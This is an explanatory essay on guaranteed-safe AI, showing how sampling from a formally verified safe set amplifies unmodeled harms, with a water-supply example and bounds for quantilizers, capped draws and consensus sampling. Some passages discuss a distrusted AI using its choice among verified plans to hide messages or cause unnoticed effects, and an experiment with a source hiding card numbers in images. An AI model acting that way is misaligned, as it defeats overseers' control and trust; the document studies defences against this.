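# Residual risk when sampling from a verified safe set

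## What does it mean to sample from a verified safe set?

Sampling from a verified safe set is a way for an AI system to choose what to do. The system draws a proposal at random, and a separate program tries to prove that the proposal meets a written safety specification. If the program finds no proof, the system discards the proposal and draws another. It acts on the first one that passes. The residual risk is the chance that this proposal still does harm, for instance because the specification doesn't cover that harm.

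The method belongs to a family of proposals that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named and described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). These proposals build on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically instead of testing the programs on examples, as ordinary engineering does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues object that testing misses problems. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A proof does not have this weakness for the cases and properties it covers.

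Suppose a city lets an AI system plan its water supply. Each plan sets how much to pump, from which sources and at what hours. The engineers write a specification that requires contamination to stay below a limit and pipe pressure to stay within a range. Some of the water comes from an aquifer that also supplies a neighbouring district's wells. The specification doesn't require that those wells not run dry. The engineers would have agreed to that requirement at once, but it never came up. This example is invented, but researchers have similar settings in mind. Dalrymple and colleagues count water supply among the infrastructure they hope to secure, and *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan of a British government research programme, lists water and wastewater operations as a possible application.

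### What the proof is about

A guaranteed-safe system has three parts besides the AI itself. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. For the city, it would cover pipes, pumps, reservoirs and water demand. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, in terms that the world model can express. The *verifier* searches for a proof, which others can inspect, that an output meets the specification according to the world model. The output is sent to the pumps only if the verifier finds such a proof.

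The verifier needs a world model because a plan is only a list of pump settings, and whether those settings contaminate the water depends on the pipes. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define the model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what could follow. Returning a set lets the modellers account for uncertainty about the probabilities. The specification then assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a policy (a rule for acting) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. For a single water plan, the result is either pass or fail.

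The proof is therefore conditional on the model, a limitation critics have emphasized. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) gives the example of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and a defective transistor could still have made the software fail. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the three-part design only moves the problem, since somebody must still show that the model matches the world and that the verification is sound.

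*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the original paper, concedes that the guarantees concern a model, but answers that a model can be vague and still be right. A model that predicts only that some temperature will stay below 50 can't forecast the exact temperature, but if the prediction is true, it can support a proof that the equipment won't overheat. Such a model is called a *sound overapproximation* because it allows for everything that can really happen, plus some things that can't. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws as a research goal and describes them as still challenging to construct.

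Uncertainty about the model weakens the guarantee by an amount we can calculate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this bound is about 90% over a hundred steps and about 37% over a thousand, which is a good reason to verify short stretches repeatedly. Even with ε at zero, the bound only covers what is in the specification. For example, a perfect model of the pipes and the aquifer could support a proof that the city's water is clean and at the right pressure, but the neighbours' wells could still go dry if the specification doesn't cover them.

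### Loopholes and where they come from

An *option* is an action, plan, program or text that the system can select. The *verified set*, S, contains the options that the verifier proves to meet the specification within the world model. *Unmodeled harm*, H, is the set of options that cause a harm that the specification or the world model leaves out. A *loophole* is an option in both sets, so the set of loopholes is L = H ∩ S.

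A plan that drains the shared aquifer while delivering clean water at the right pressure is a loophole. A plan that drains the aquifer and also contaminates the water is in H but not in L, because the verifier rejects it for the contamination. The verifier will also produce some *false rejections*, which are harmless plans it rejects because it can't find a proof for them.

The dry wells result from a missing requirement. The world model might predict them accurately, but the verifier would still pass the plan because no clause of the specification forbids them. A wrong world model creates a different kind of loophole. Suppose the engineers add a clause to protect the wells, but their model shows an unbroken layer of clay between the city's water and the district's. If the clay has a gap in it, the plan passes verification and the wells still run dry. A third kind of loophole is verifier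 error, where the specification and the model are both correct but a bug lets a bad plan pass. This case stretches the definitions a little, since the specification does cover the harm, but it fits if S means whatever the verifier in fact accepts and H includes the harms it should have caught.

All three kinds of fault have turned up in formally verified software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, went through three systems designed to run across several machines, each with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs:

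- Two concerned specifications. One system's specification did not guarantee that each request would take effect exactly once, which matters when the network duplicates a packet.
- Eleven sat in the layer where the verified code meets the operating system and the network, and where the developers' assumptions about both came in. One server crashed because its developers had assumed that a single system call would always return a client's whole request.
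- Three were in the verification tools, and two of those allowed incorrect programs to pass.

The same researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered and found none. The bugs they did find were outside what the proofs covered. The proportions don't mean much, since the study looked at three research prototypes and left out the core of the verifier. But wrong assumptions about the environment are common elsewhere too. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) gives the example of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates other programs. Its protocol treats a certain action as one step, but the code carries it out as several concurrent operations. A model of the protocol alone can't expose the bugs that appear when those operations interleave.

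The three sources of residual risk need different fixes. Verifier error is probably the easiest to contain, because although finding a proof may take an enormous search, a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. They suggest monitoring to guard against a wrong world model. The system compares what happens with what the model predicted, and switches to a simple backup when the two differ. Neither measure addresses a missing requirement. If the model correctly predicts that the water table will fall, the readings match the prediction and no alarm goes off.

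### Can anyone write a complete specification?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide, from level 0 (none) to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in all contexts. Nobody in this debate claims to have a level 7 specification. The city's two clauses would be at level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties. Writing such rules is routine for automated controllers, but it gets harder as a system's setting becomes more open-ended.

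Part of the difficulty is that a specification can be checked only against what people want. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) makes this point about AI-written code and gives an example. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that should return the elements two lists have in common. The specification required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

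An automated test caught that mistake. Such tests change a known correct answer and check whether the specification rejects the changed version. This works well for lists, but for the city, somebody would have to supply an example of a plan that goes wrong by draining the wells, and anyone who could do that could have written the missing clause.

Some critics think the gap can never close. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who holds that "safety in an open world cannot be proved" because a proof would require a perfect account of one's own uncertainty. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not merely practical. Part of his case is that even simplified forms of what he calls semantic self-verification are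 NP-complete, which puts them in a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. But that result is about how hard checking is computationally, and it doesn't show that a list of requirements for one waterworks must leave something out.

The reply to the critics makes four points. First, a specification only has to define the states that a system must avoid in one context, not capture all human preferences. Second, it can demand less than safety by requiring only that the advanced controller stay where a simpler backup controller could still return the system to a safe state. Third, narrow AI systems can look for gaps in a draft specification by generating surprising consequences of it. Fourth, other approaches to AI safety face the same gap between intention and specification, usually without a written text that anyone can audit.

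These are decent answers to the charge that the approach is useless, but weaker ones to the charge that specifications will have gaps. A backup controller can only return the system to a state that somebody has defined as safe, and if the definition omits the wells, a drained aquifer counts as safe. The last answer is more or less an admission that gaps will occur, although a public text is a real advantage because the neighbouring district could read it and object. Ammann expects the problem to matter more as AI makes proofs easier to produce, since trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

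It therefore seems sensible to assume that S contains some loopholes and to ask how likely the system is to pick one, which depends on how it samples from S.

### Drawing until something passes

Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how the AI generates its outputs. Usually a great many plans would pass the verifier, so there must be some way to choose one for the city. Random sampling draws plans from a *base distribution*, P, which gives the probability of each option before any check. P might imitate people, giving each plan the probability that a human water engineer would propose it, or it might come from sampling a language model. The *acceptance probability*, P(S), is the probability that a single draw lands in the verified set.

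1. Draw an option from P.
2. Run the verifier on it.
3. If the verifier finds no proof, discard the option and return to step 1.
4. If it finds one, stop and act on that option.

Statisticians call this rejection sampling. The output follows the *restricted distribution*, which is P with everything outside S removed and the rest scaled up to total one. Discarding a draw doesn't affect later draws, so each new draw has the same odds as the first. If engineers are twice as likely to propose plan A as plan B, and both plans pass, the system will end up with A twice as often as B. The probability that P gave to plans outside S goes to the plans that pass, in proportion to what each already had. Those plans include loopholes, such as a plan that passes but drains the wells. The filter makes that plan more probable by the same factor as a good plan, and the factor grows as P(S) shrinks.

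All this requires that P stay fixed and that the verifier give the same result for the same option every time. A system that uses the verifier's feedback to revise its next attempt, as coding agents do when a test fails, is no longer drawing from P, and its results may not follow the restricted distribution. The procedure also never ends if no option can pass, so a real system needs a rule for when to stop.

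Choosing a verified plan at random can be safer than taking the cheapest one, because cost is a *proxy score*, a measurable stand-in for what the city wants. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued against maximizing scores like this. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* repeats an example in which an AI system has the task of winning money on the stock market. Its objective contains nothing about market crashes, so it has no reason to avoid causing one. Similarly, pumping hard from a shared aquifer may be cheap for the city because the neighbours bear part of the harm, so a search for the cheapest verified plan could select it. A random draw doesn't seek out the cheapest plan. If P imitates engineers who know about the wells and never thought to mention them, draining plans are rare in P to begin with, and P reflects some knowledge that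 the specification lacks.

Dalrymple and colleagues make a related point in a footnote, that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". Once a plan passes, optimising it further gains nothing, but ranking the plans that pass brings the pressure back.

Random choice may also help if one distrusts the AI that proposes the plans. With thousands of acceptable plans available, a capable AI could use its choice to pass on a hidden message or cause effects that humans would not notice. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests either proving that only one solution exists, so that the AI can only give it or decline, or limiting how much information the choice can carry. Sampling from a distribution that the AI doesn't control would remove its choice, but this doesn't help if the distribution is the distrusted AI's own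 output.

Sampling gives up some performance, since a random acceptable plan will usually cost the city more than the cheapest one. Taylor's proposed compromise, the quantilizer, draws at random from the higher-scoring part of P. MIRI warns that the quantilizer depends strongly on how one specifies the distribution. The same is true of plain sampling from S. If the engineers whom P imitates don't know about the neighbours' wells either, they may quite often propose plans that drain those wells.

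## How much does the restriction raise the probability of an unmodeled harm?

Sampling only from verified options multiplies the probability of each loophole by 1/P(S), where P(S) is the probability that a draw from the base distribution passes verification. If 2% of draws pass, each loophole becomes 50 times as likely. The total probability of the unmodeled harm can still fall, because the verifier may reject many harmful options for other reasons.

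### Where the factor comes from

Let P(x) be the probability that a single draw produces x, an option that passes verification. The system acts on x if it draws x first or after only failures. Each draw fails with probability 1 − P(S).

1. The probability of acting on x at the first draw is P(x).
2. The probability of acting on x at the second draw is (1 − P(S)) × P(x), since the first draw has to fail.
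3. At draw number k, the probability is (1 − P(S))ᵏ⁻¹ × P(x).
4. Adding these up gives P(x) × [1 + (1 − P(S)) + (1 − P(S))² + …].
5. The series in brackets is geometric and sums to 1/P(S), so the total is P(x)/P(S).

The selection rule gives every option outside S probability zero and divides the probability of every option inside S by P(S). Every loophole lies inside S, so the total probability of the loopholes goes from P(L) to P(L)/P(S). The *amplification factor*, how many times more probable an option is under the selection rule than under the base distribution, is therefore 1/P(S) for every option that passes.

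The derivation assumes nothing about x except that it passes. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for language models whose output must meet a hard constraint. The paper presents the unchanged odds between passing outputs as an advantage, because the restriction then doesn't distort what the model has learned. But the odds of a loophole relative to the good options also stay the same.

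The factor can be large even for constraints that sound easy. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues sampled short texts from a small language model and kept those that contained the word "amazing". Only about 0.23% did, so the factor was about 435. In another, a model continued stories with gloomy openings, and a classifier accepted only those with a joyful last sentence. About 0.5% passed, for a factor of 200. Neither constraint concerned factual accuracy, so if a text with a factual error passed, its probability rose by the same factor as that of any other text that passed.

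### Each loophole and the harm as a whole

Before the restriction, the probability of the unmodeled harm is P(H), which counts every harmful option, including those the verifier would reject. After the restriction, only the loopholes remain, and their probability is P(L)/P(S). A verifier with a 2% acceptance probability therefore doesn't necessarily make the harm 50 times as likely.

To compare the two, write P(S given H) for the probability that an option passes if it causes the unmodeled harm. Then P(L) = P(H) × P(S given H), and the probability of the harm goes from P(H) to

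P(H) × P(S given H) / P(S).

The ratio P(S given H)/P(S) is the pass rate of harmful options divided by the pass rate of all options. If harmful options pass less often than average, the ratio is below one and the restriction lowers the overall risk, even though it raises the probability of each harmful option that still passes.

Suppose the city's AI draws from 1,000,000 equally likely plans. The verifier passes 20,000 of them, so P(S) is 2%. Of the million plans, 1,000 would drain the neighbouring district's wells, so a draw with no verifier does this 0.1% of the time. The risk after verification depends on how many of those 1,000 plans pass:

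| Draining plans that pass | P(S given H) | P(S given H)/P(S) | Risk to the wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5 | 10 in 20,000, or 0.05% |
| 20 | 2% | 1 | 20 in 20,000, or 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50 | 1,000 in 20,000, or 5% |

In all three cases, the probability of each draining plan that passes rises by a factor of 50, from one in a million to one in 20,000. If 10 such plans pass, the verifier has rejected 99% of draining plans and 98% of plans overall, so the risk to the wells falls by half. If 20 pass, it has rejected draining plans at the same rate as plans overall, so the risk is unchanged. If all 1,000 pass, the risk also rises by a factor of 50.

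The restriction can raise or lower the probability of the harm, depending on how the harm relates to the clauses the engineers wrote. If pumping hard enough to drain the aquifer usually pushes the pipe pressure out of range, the verifier will reject most draining plans for a reason unrelated to the wells. If instead the aquifer is the city's cleanest source, and plans that rely on it meet the contamination limit more easily than plans that draw on the river, draining plans will pass more often than average. The engineers wrote the specification without considering the wells, so there's no general reason to expect either result.

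Someone who doesn't know P(S given H) has to assume it could be as high as one, which makes P(H)/P(S), or 5% here, the upper bound on the risk. The true risk could be a hundredth of that, as it is when only 10 draining plans pass.

The verifier can still be worth using, because the 0.1% and the 5% cover only the risk to the wells. If 300,000 of the million plans would contaminate the city's water, an unverified draw has a 30% chance of picking one of them, and a correct verifier with a correct world model reduces that chance to zero. A city might reasonably accept a 5% risk to the wells in exchange, though the neighbours might not.

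### When some harms are worse than others

So far a plan has either drained the wells or not. Real harms come in sizes, and a plan that lowers the water table by a metre is not as bad as one that leaves the district without water. To cover this, let C(x) be the cost of the harm that option x causes, with C(x) at zero or above for every option. Nobody needs to know what C is. The bound on its expected value takes four steps:

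1. After the restriction, the expected cost is the sum, over the verified options, of [P(x)/P(S)] × C(x).
2. The factor 1/P(S) is the same in every term, so it can go in front of the sum.
3. What remains is the sum of P(x) × C(x) over the verified options. Including the rejected options as well can only increase this sum or leave it alone, because no cost is negative.
4. The sum over all options is the expected cost of a single unverified draw. The restriction therefore multiplies the expected cost by at most 1/P(S).

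MIRI reports the same kind of bound for Taylor's quantilizer, which samples from a top-scoring fraction of the base distribution. The expected harm from sampling the top 10% is at most 10 times that from sampling the whole distribution, and for the top 1% it is at most 100 times. The arithmetic matches that for a verified safe set because both methods discard part of the distribution and scale up the rest. The bound doesn't depend on whether a proxy score or a verifier determines which part is discarded.

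The bound is useful here because it covers harms that nobody has thought of. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) rely on the same feature in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. To stop a generative model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data, they compare it with a "safe" model that never had access to the work in question. If no single output is more than, say, 50 times as probable as it is under the safe model, then no set of outputs is either, because one can add up the inequality over the set. The model therefore produces something close to the copyrighted work at most 50 times as often as a model that could only do so by coincidence. This holds without a list of which outputs are too close. Likewise, the city can apply the bound to its neighbours' losses without having heard of the aquifer.

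Verification can lower the probability of harm while raising its expected cost. Suppose that, in the case where 10 of the 1,000 draining plans pass, the 990 rejected plans would each have cost the neighbours $100,000 in deeper wells, while the 10 that pass would each cost them $50 million. An unverified draw has an expected cost of about $600. A verified draw has an expected cost of $25,000, which is 10 in 20,000 times $50 million. The chance of damage has halved, but the expected damage has risen about 42 times, close to the limit of 50. The verifier could easily pass only the most damaging of the draining plans if steady, heavy pumping is easier to prove safe for the pipes than pumping in bursts.

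The bound also requires that costs can't be negative. Suppose ordinary plans do about $1 million of damage on average and about $1 million of good to somebody else. The net cost is zero, but multiplying that by 50 would give the wrong limit, because the bound applies only to the damage. The expected damage could rise to as much as $50 million, and the good might not grow with it. MIRI mentions a related weakness in quantilizers, which behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. So the bound is most useful when the base distribution is already fairly harmless.

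### What a stricter verifier does

Engineers who worry about loopholes might ask for a stricter verifier. Suppose it passes only 2,000 plans instead of 20,000, but the 10 draining plans that passed before still pass. The acceptance probability is now 0.2% and the amplification factor is 500. The risk to the wells is 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%, which is ten times the risk with the looser verifier and five times the risk with no verifier.

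The stricter verifier rejects 18,000 plans that the looser one accepted, none of which harmed the wells, and it accepts nothing that the looser one would have rejected. The probability of the rejected plans now goes to the remaining ones, including the loopholes. If those 18,000 plans were harmless in every other way too, all of those rejections were false. Under random sampling, false rejections make the system less safe, in addition to the usual loss of usefulness from having fewer good options and taking longer to find one.

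Some false rejections would occur even with good engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that the world model overapproximate the effects of the AI's actions where feasible, and such a model allows for some things that can't happen. If the city's model includes a surge in demand larger than the population could ever produce, the verifier will reject plans that fail only during that surge, even though they would have been fine in practice. A verifier with a time limit will also reject some plans that meet the specification because it can't find a proof in time. How often this happens is an empirical question.

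A stricter verifier doesn't necessarily raise the risk. With equally likely plans, the risk is the number of loopholes that pass divided by the number of plans that pass. A stricter verifier reduces both numbers, and the risk falls if the loopholes fall by a larger proportion. Going from 20,000 plans to 2,000 removes 90% of the plans, so the new verifier has to remove more than 90% of the loopholes to lower the risk. If it leaves one of the 10 plans that drain the wells, the risk is one in 2,000, or 0.05%, the same as before, and if it leaves none, the risk to the wells is zero.

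If a verifier became stricter by rejecting nine in ten plans at random, the risk would stay about the same on average. The example went badly because the extra strictness was unrelated to the wells, and the draining plans happened to survive it. Requiring wider safety margins on pipe pressure could easily have that effect if the draining plans already keep the pressure very steady. Requiring that the city not pump much more from any source than it did last year would probably have the opposite effect. That rule would reject plenty of harmless plans, but it would also reject nearly all the draining plans, even without mentioning the neighbours.

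The same reasoning applies when the safe set grows. Suppose the engineers improve the proof search, so that it finds proofs for 20,000 plans that it used to reject. If all of these plans are harmless, the same 10 loopholes are now spread among 40,000 plans and the risk halves to 0.025%. But if they include 30 draining plans that the old search couldn't find proofs for, there are 40 loopholes among the 40,000 plans and the risk doubles to 0.1%. Better proof search lowers the risk when loopholes are rarer among the newly accepted plans than among the old ones.

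### Counting draws and bits

A low acceptance probability also makes the system slower by the same factor. Let N be the average number of draws until one passes. The system always makes one draw. With probability 1 − P(S), that draw fails and the system needs another N draws on average. So N = 1 + (1 − P(S)) × N, which gives N = 1/P(S). In the city's case, this means 50 draws per plan on average with the looser verifier and 500 with the stricter one.

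The amplification factor equals the expected number of draws, so the engineers can estimate it by counting draws. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, use this kind of count to detect when a constrained language model has hardly any valid continuations left. They also warn that although the number of draws is an unbiased estimate of 1/P(S), its reciprocal is a biased estimate of P(S). When P(S) is 2%, the reciprocal averages about 8%, because a plan occasionally passes on the first or second draw and gives an estimate of 100% or 50%.

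Their remedy is to keep drawing until several options have been accepted. If it takes T draws to get L + 1 acceptances (here L is a count, not the set of loopholes), then L/(T − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the acceptance rate. For example, if the eleventh acceptance comes on draw 501, the estimate is 10/500, or 2%. This measures how much the restriction amplifies loopholes, but not how many there are.

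The number of draws also measures amplification only if the draws come straight from the base distribution. Lipkin and colleagues describe a sampler that never retries a rejected item. It needs fewer draws, but its output follows the same restricted distribution, so every item that passes gains as much probability as before. Kim and colleagues save time by training a second model to propose outputs that are more likely to pass. If the training worked perfectly, the second model would reproduce the restricted distribution and its first draw would always pass, but a text containing "amazing" would still be about 435 times as probable as under the original model. The comparison with the original model is the one that matters for safety if that model was the one that imitated careful people.

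We can measure selection in *bits*, where each bit halves the acceptance probability. An acceptance probability of one half is one bit of selection and an amplification factor of 2, one quarter is two bits and a factor of 4, and in general the number of bits is log₂(1/P(S)). The city's looser verifier applies about 5.6 bits and the stricter one about 9. Lipkin and colleagues and Kim and colleagues note that this number is also the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the restricted distribution from the base distribution, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The two are equal because the divergence averages the logarithm of the amplification factor over the options the system selects, and here those options all have the same factor.

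In bits, the multiplication becomes a subtraction. A harm with a base probability of one in a million is about 20 bits rare. Ten bits of selection can remove at most ten of those, so the harm's probability rises to at most about one in a thousand. Vyas and colleagues also count in bits. One of their algorithms draws an output and rejects it if it is more than 2ᵏ times as probable as under the safe model. This alone would give a guarantee of k bits, but drawing again after each rejection raises the probability of the outputs that pass, so the guarantee weakens to k bits plus the bits of selection. They suggest setting the threshold so that half the draws pass, which adds exactly one bit.

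The same calculation applies when a specification has many clauses. Suppose the city's engineers write ten clauses, and each rejects half of the plans that satisfied the previous ones. Each clause rules out the harm it describes, but it also doubles the probability of every loophole that satisfies it. Together, the ten clauses apply ten bits of selection, so any loophole that satisfies them all is 1,024 times as probable as it was under the base distribution.

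## Can another selection rule or a refusal to answer lower the risk?

Any rule that always acts on a verified option must multiply the probability of at least one option by 1/P(S) or more. The restricted distribution is the only one that multiplies no option's probability by more than 1/P(S). A system that sometimes refuses to answer can get below this limit, but its risk per answer stays the same, so a user who keeps asking until it answers faces the original risk.

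### Why no other rule has a lower maximum

Suppose a rule always picks from S and picks option x with probability Q(x). Suppose also that it makes no option more than c times as likely as it is under P, so Q(x) ≤ c × P(x) for every x in S.

1. Add up both sides over all of S.
2. The left side comes to one, because the rule always picks something from S.
3. The right side comes to c × P(S).
4. So 1 ≤ c × P(S), which means that c is at least 1/P(S).

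If c is exactly 1/P(S), the limits for the verified options sum to one. Their probabilities must also sum to one, so each option's probability must equal its limit. This gives Q(x) = P(x)/P(S) for every verified option, which is the restricted distribution.

For the city, the restricted distribution has a factor of 50. A rule that draws evenly from only half of the passing plans has a factor of 100, and a rule that always picks the same plan has a factor of a million. That last rule might still be perfectly safe, because most verified plans leave the wells alone, but the proof concerns the worst case, where the harmful plans could be anywhere in S. Engineers who knew that heavy aquifer use was dangerous could lower the risk by making such plans less likely.

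Among distributions Q that select only from S, the restricted distribution also has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base distribution P. For a verified option x, P(x) is P(S) times the restricted probability of x, so the logarithm of Q(x)/P(x) is log(1/P(S)) plus the logarithm of Q(x) over the restricted probability. The average of the last term under Q is the divergence of Q from the restricted distribution. This is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so the minimum divergence from P is log(1/P(S)).

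For safety, the maximum factor is a better measure than the divergence, which is an average and can stay small even when one rare option becomes much more likely. Suppose a rule follows the restricted distribution 99.9% of the time and otherwise picks one particular draining plan. This adds only about 0.003 bits to the divergence, but it makes that plan 1,050 times as likely as under the base distribution instead of 50 times.

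### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer first fixes a limit on amplification, then gets the best score within that limit. It ranks the options by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the base probability, and samples from the remaining options in proportion to P.

Taylor states the limit as a constraint on costs. For every nonnegative cost function, the expected cost under the rule may be at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution. One such function assigns a cost of one to a single option x and zero to everything else. Its expected cost is the probability of x, so Q(x) can't exceed P(x)/q. Conversely, if every option's probability is within this cap, the rule satisfies the cost constraint, by the same addition that gave the bound on expected harm for the verified set.

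The proof that the quantilizer is optimal is short when the constraint caps each option at 1/q times its base probability. The highest expected score comes from giving the top-scoring option all the probability the cap allows, then doing the same for the next one, until the total reaches one. This happens when the chosen options have a combined base probability of q, though the last option may get only part of its allowance. The result is the quantilizer, so no other rule under the same cap has a higher expected score.

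If the score is 1 for a verified option and 0 for any other, and q equals P(S), then the top fraction q is exactly S and the quantilizer is the restricted distribution. If the city doubles q from 2% to 4%, the factor in the cap falls from 50 to 25, but the verified plans then receive only half of the probability, and the other half goes to plans that failed verification. Ranking the verified plans by cost as well would mean a smaller q and a higher cap.

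The quantilizer's guarantee depends on what the score leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into a measured part and an unmeasured part. If the unmeasured part can only do harm, and lowers the base distribution's average performance by k, it lowers the quantilizer's by at most k/q. If it can also do good, up to c per option, the maximum loss rises by c(1 − q)/q, which is 49c when q is 2%. If the good has no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee. Sampling from the base distribution still has one, because its average loss is k however the unmeasured part varies across options.

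Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In each, an agent trained to maximize the proxy score found a way to game it. For example, an agent rewarded for leaning forward fell over instead of walking. The quantilizers did better than these agents on all three tasks, but plain imitation of the demonstrations did somewhat better than the quantilizers on two of them, including a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on samples, so they only approximated the rule in the theorem.

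### Stopping after a fixed number of draws

The minimum factor of 1/P(S) applies to rules that always act. A system can also give up after a set number of draws, N, and return nothing or a fixed default. The chance that at least one of N draws passes is 1 − (1 − P(S))ᴺ, and this is the answer rate. An answer, when it comes, still follows the restricted distribution, so the probability of acting on a loophole is

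P(L) × [1 − (1 − P(S))ᴺ] / P(S).

This is never more than N × P(L), because each draw produces a loophole with probability P(L) and there are at most N draws.

Suppose again that P(S) is 2% and that 10 of the million plans are loopholes, so P(L) is 0.00001:

| Draws allowed | Answer rate | Risk per request | Risk per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.009% | 0.05% |
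| 50 | 64% | 0.032% | 0.05% |
| No limit | 100% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

With a single draw, every verified plan keeps its base probability and every other plan's probability drops to zero. The verifier therefore can't make any harm more likely than it was, even one the specification leaves out. But the city gets a plan for only one in 50 requests.

The last column doesn't change, because the cap only affects how often the system answers. If a user gets no plan after ten draws and asks again, the system continues the same sequence of draws. With a cap of ten, a user who keeps asking until they get a plan needs between five and six requests on average and faces the full 0.05% risk. To keep the cap's benefit, the city would have to limit the total number of draws for a job, including draws for slightly reworded requests.

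The arithmetic also leaves out any harm from a refusal. A city's pumps have to run, so somebody must supply a plan when the system doesn't. Suppose human engineers write it, and their plans drain the wells 0.1% of the time. With one draw allowed, the total risk is 0.001% plus 98% of 0.1%, or about 0.099%. That is nearly twice the risk of letting the system draw without limit. Refusing lowers the risk only if the fallback is safer than the verified sample. Last year's schedule might be safer if the wells survived it and conditions haven't changed.

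A cap on draws can lower the risk per answer when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the city's requests have an acceptance probability of 50% and half have one of 0.5%, and P(L) is 0.00001 for both. Without a cap, the risk per answer is 0.002% for the easy requests and 0.2% for the hard ones, or about 0.1% overall. With a cap of ten draws, the system answers nearly all the easy requests and about 5% of the hard ones. The overall risk per answer drops to about 0.011% because most of the refused requests are hard ones, where amplification is greatest.

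Refusing to answer resembles selective prediction, which *BARS* (2026) describes as letting a model abstain when it is uncertain, so that it answers fewer questions but has a lower risk of error. Within a single request, however, a cap on draws doesn't lower the risk, because whether the system answers depends only on chance, regardless of whether the plan is good or a loophole.

### Requiring several models to agree

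Abstention can lower the risk further when there is some evidence about which outputs to distrust. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gets this evidence by comparing several models. Its method is meant for harms that inspection can't reliably detect, such as a secret message encoded in an ordinary-looking image or a security hole planted in a long program. The method requires at least s of k models to be safe, but doesn't require knowing which ones. An output that several models could easily have produced is then less suspicious than one that only a single model would produce.

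The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models assigns to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start a new round. After R rejections, abstain.

With three models, two of them assumed safe, the algorithm always accepts an output if all three assign it the same probability. If one model assigns an output a probability of 50% and the other two assign it one in a million, the chance of accepting it is about six in a million.

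The probability of drawing an output in step 1 is its average probability under all k models, which cancels the denominator in step 3. So one round returns a given output with a probability equal to the average of its s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed its average probability under the safe models. Summing over all harmful outputs shows that the probability of returning one in a single round is at most the average risk of the safe models. Over R rounds, it is at most R times that risk. The same reasoning gave N × P(L), and again it doesn't require anyone to identify which outputs are harmful.

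Let Z be the probability that one round accepts, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the average of each output's s smallest probabilities. The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ, so Z corresponds to P(S) for a verifier. Kalai and colleagues prove that any rule that never abstains has a worst-case factor of at least 1/Z, and that exactly one distribution attains this bound. The proof is essentially the one for verified sets, since any other distribution must give some output more probability, and that output might be the harmful one. They also show that the worst-case factor is proportional to the answer rate, so no rule can abstain less often than theirs without raising the worst-case risk, or lower that risk without abstaining more often. The same holds for capped draws from a verified set, where a rule with answer rate a has a factor of at least a/P(S).

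The method also limits how much information a hostile model can communicate. Kalai and colleagues show that the algorithm is equivalent to one in which the safe models draw R candidates and the unsafe models influence only which candidate, if any, the algorithm returns. This choice among R + 1 possibilities can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.3 bits for R = 4.

One experiment tested consensus sampling with the image generator Janus-Pro-7B on 30 prompts. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none at any R from 1 to 4, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to 23%, 10% and zero at R = 2, 3 and 4. With so few prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could still be as high as 12%.

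The experiment was also an easy case, and Kalai and colleagues call it a sanity check. The hostile source gave probability one to its own image and zero to anything else, which made it easy to spot. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they agreed completely. Here Z is one half, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and about 6%. The observed rates are a little lower but within the margin of error.

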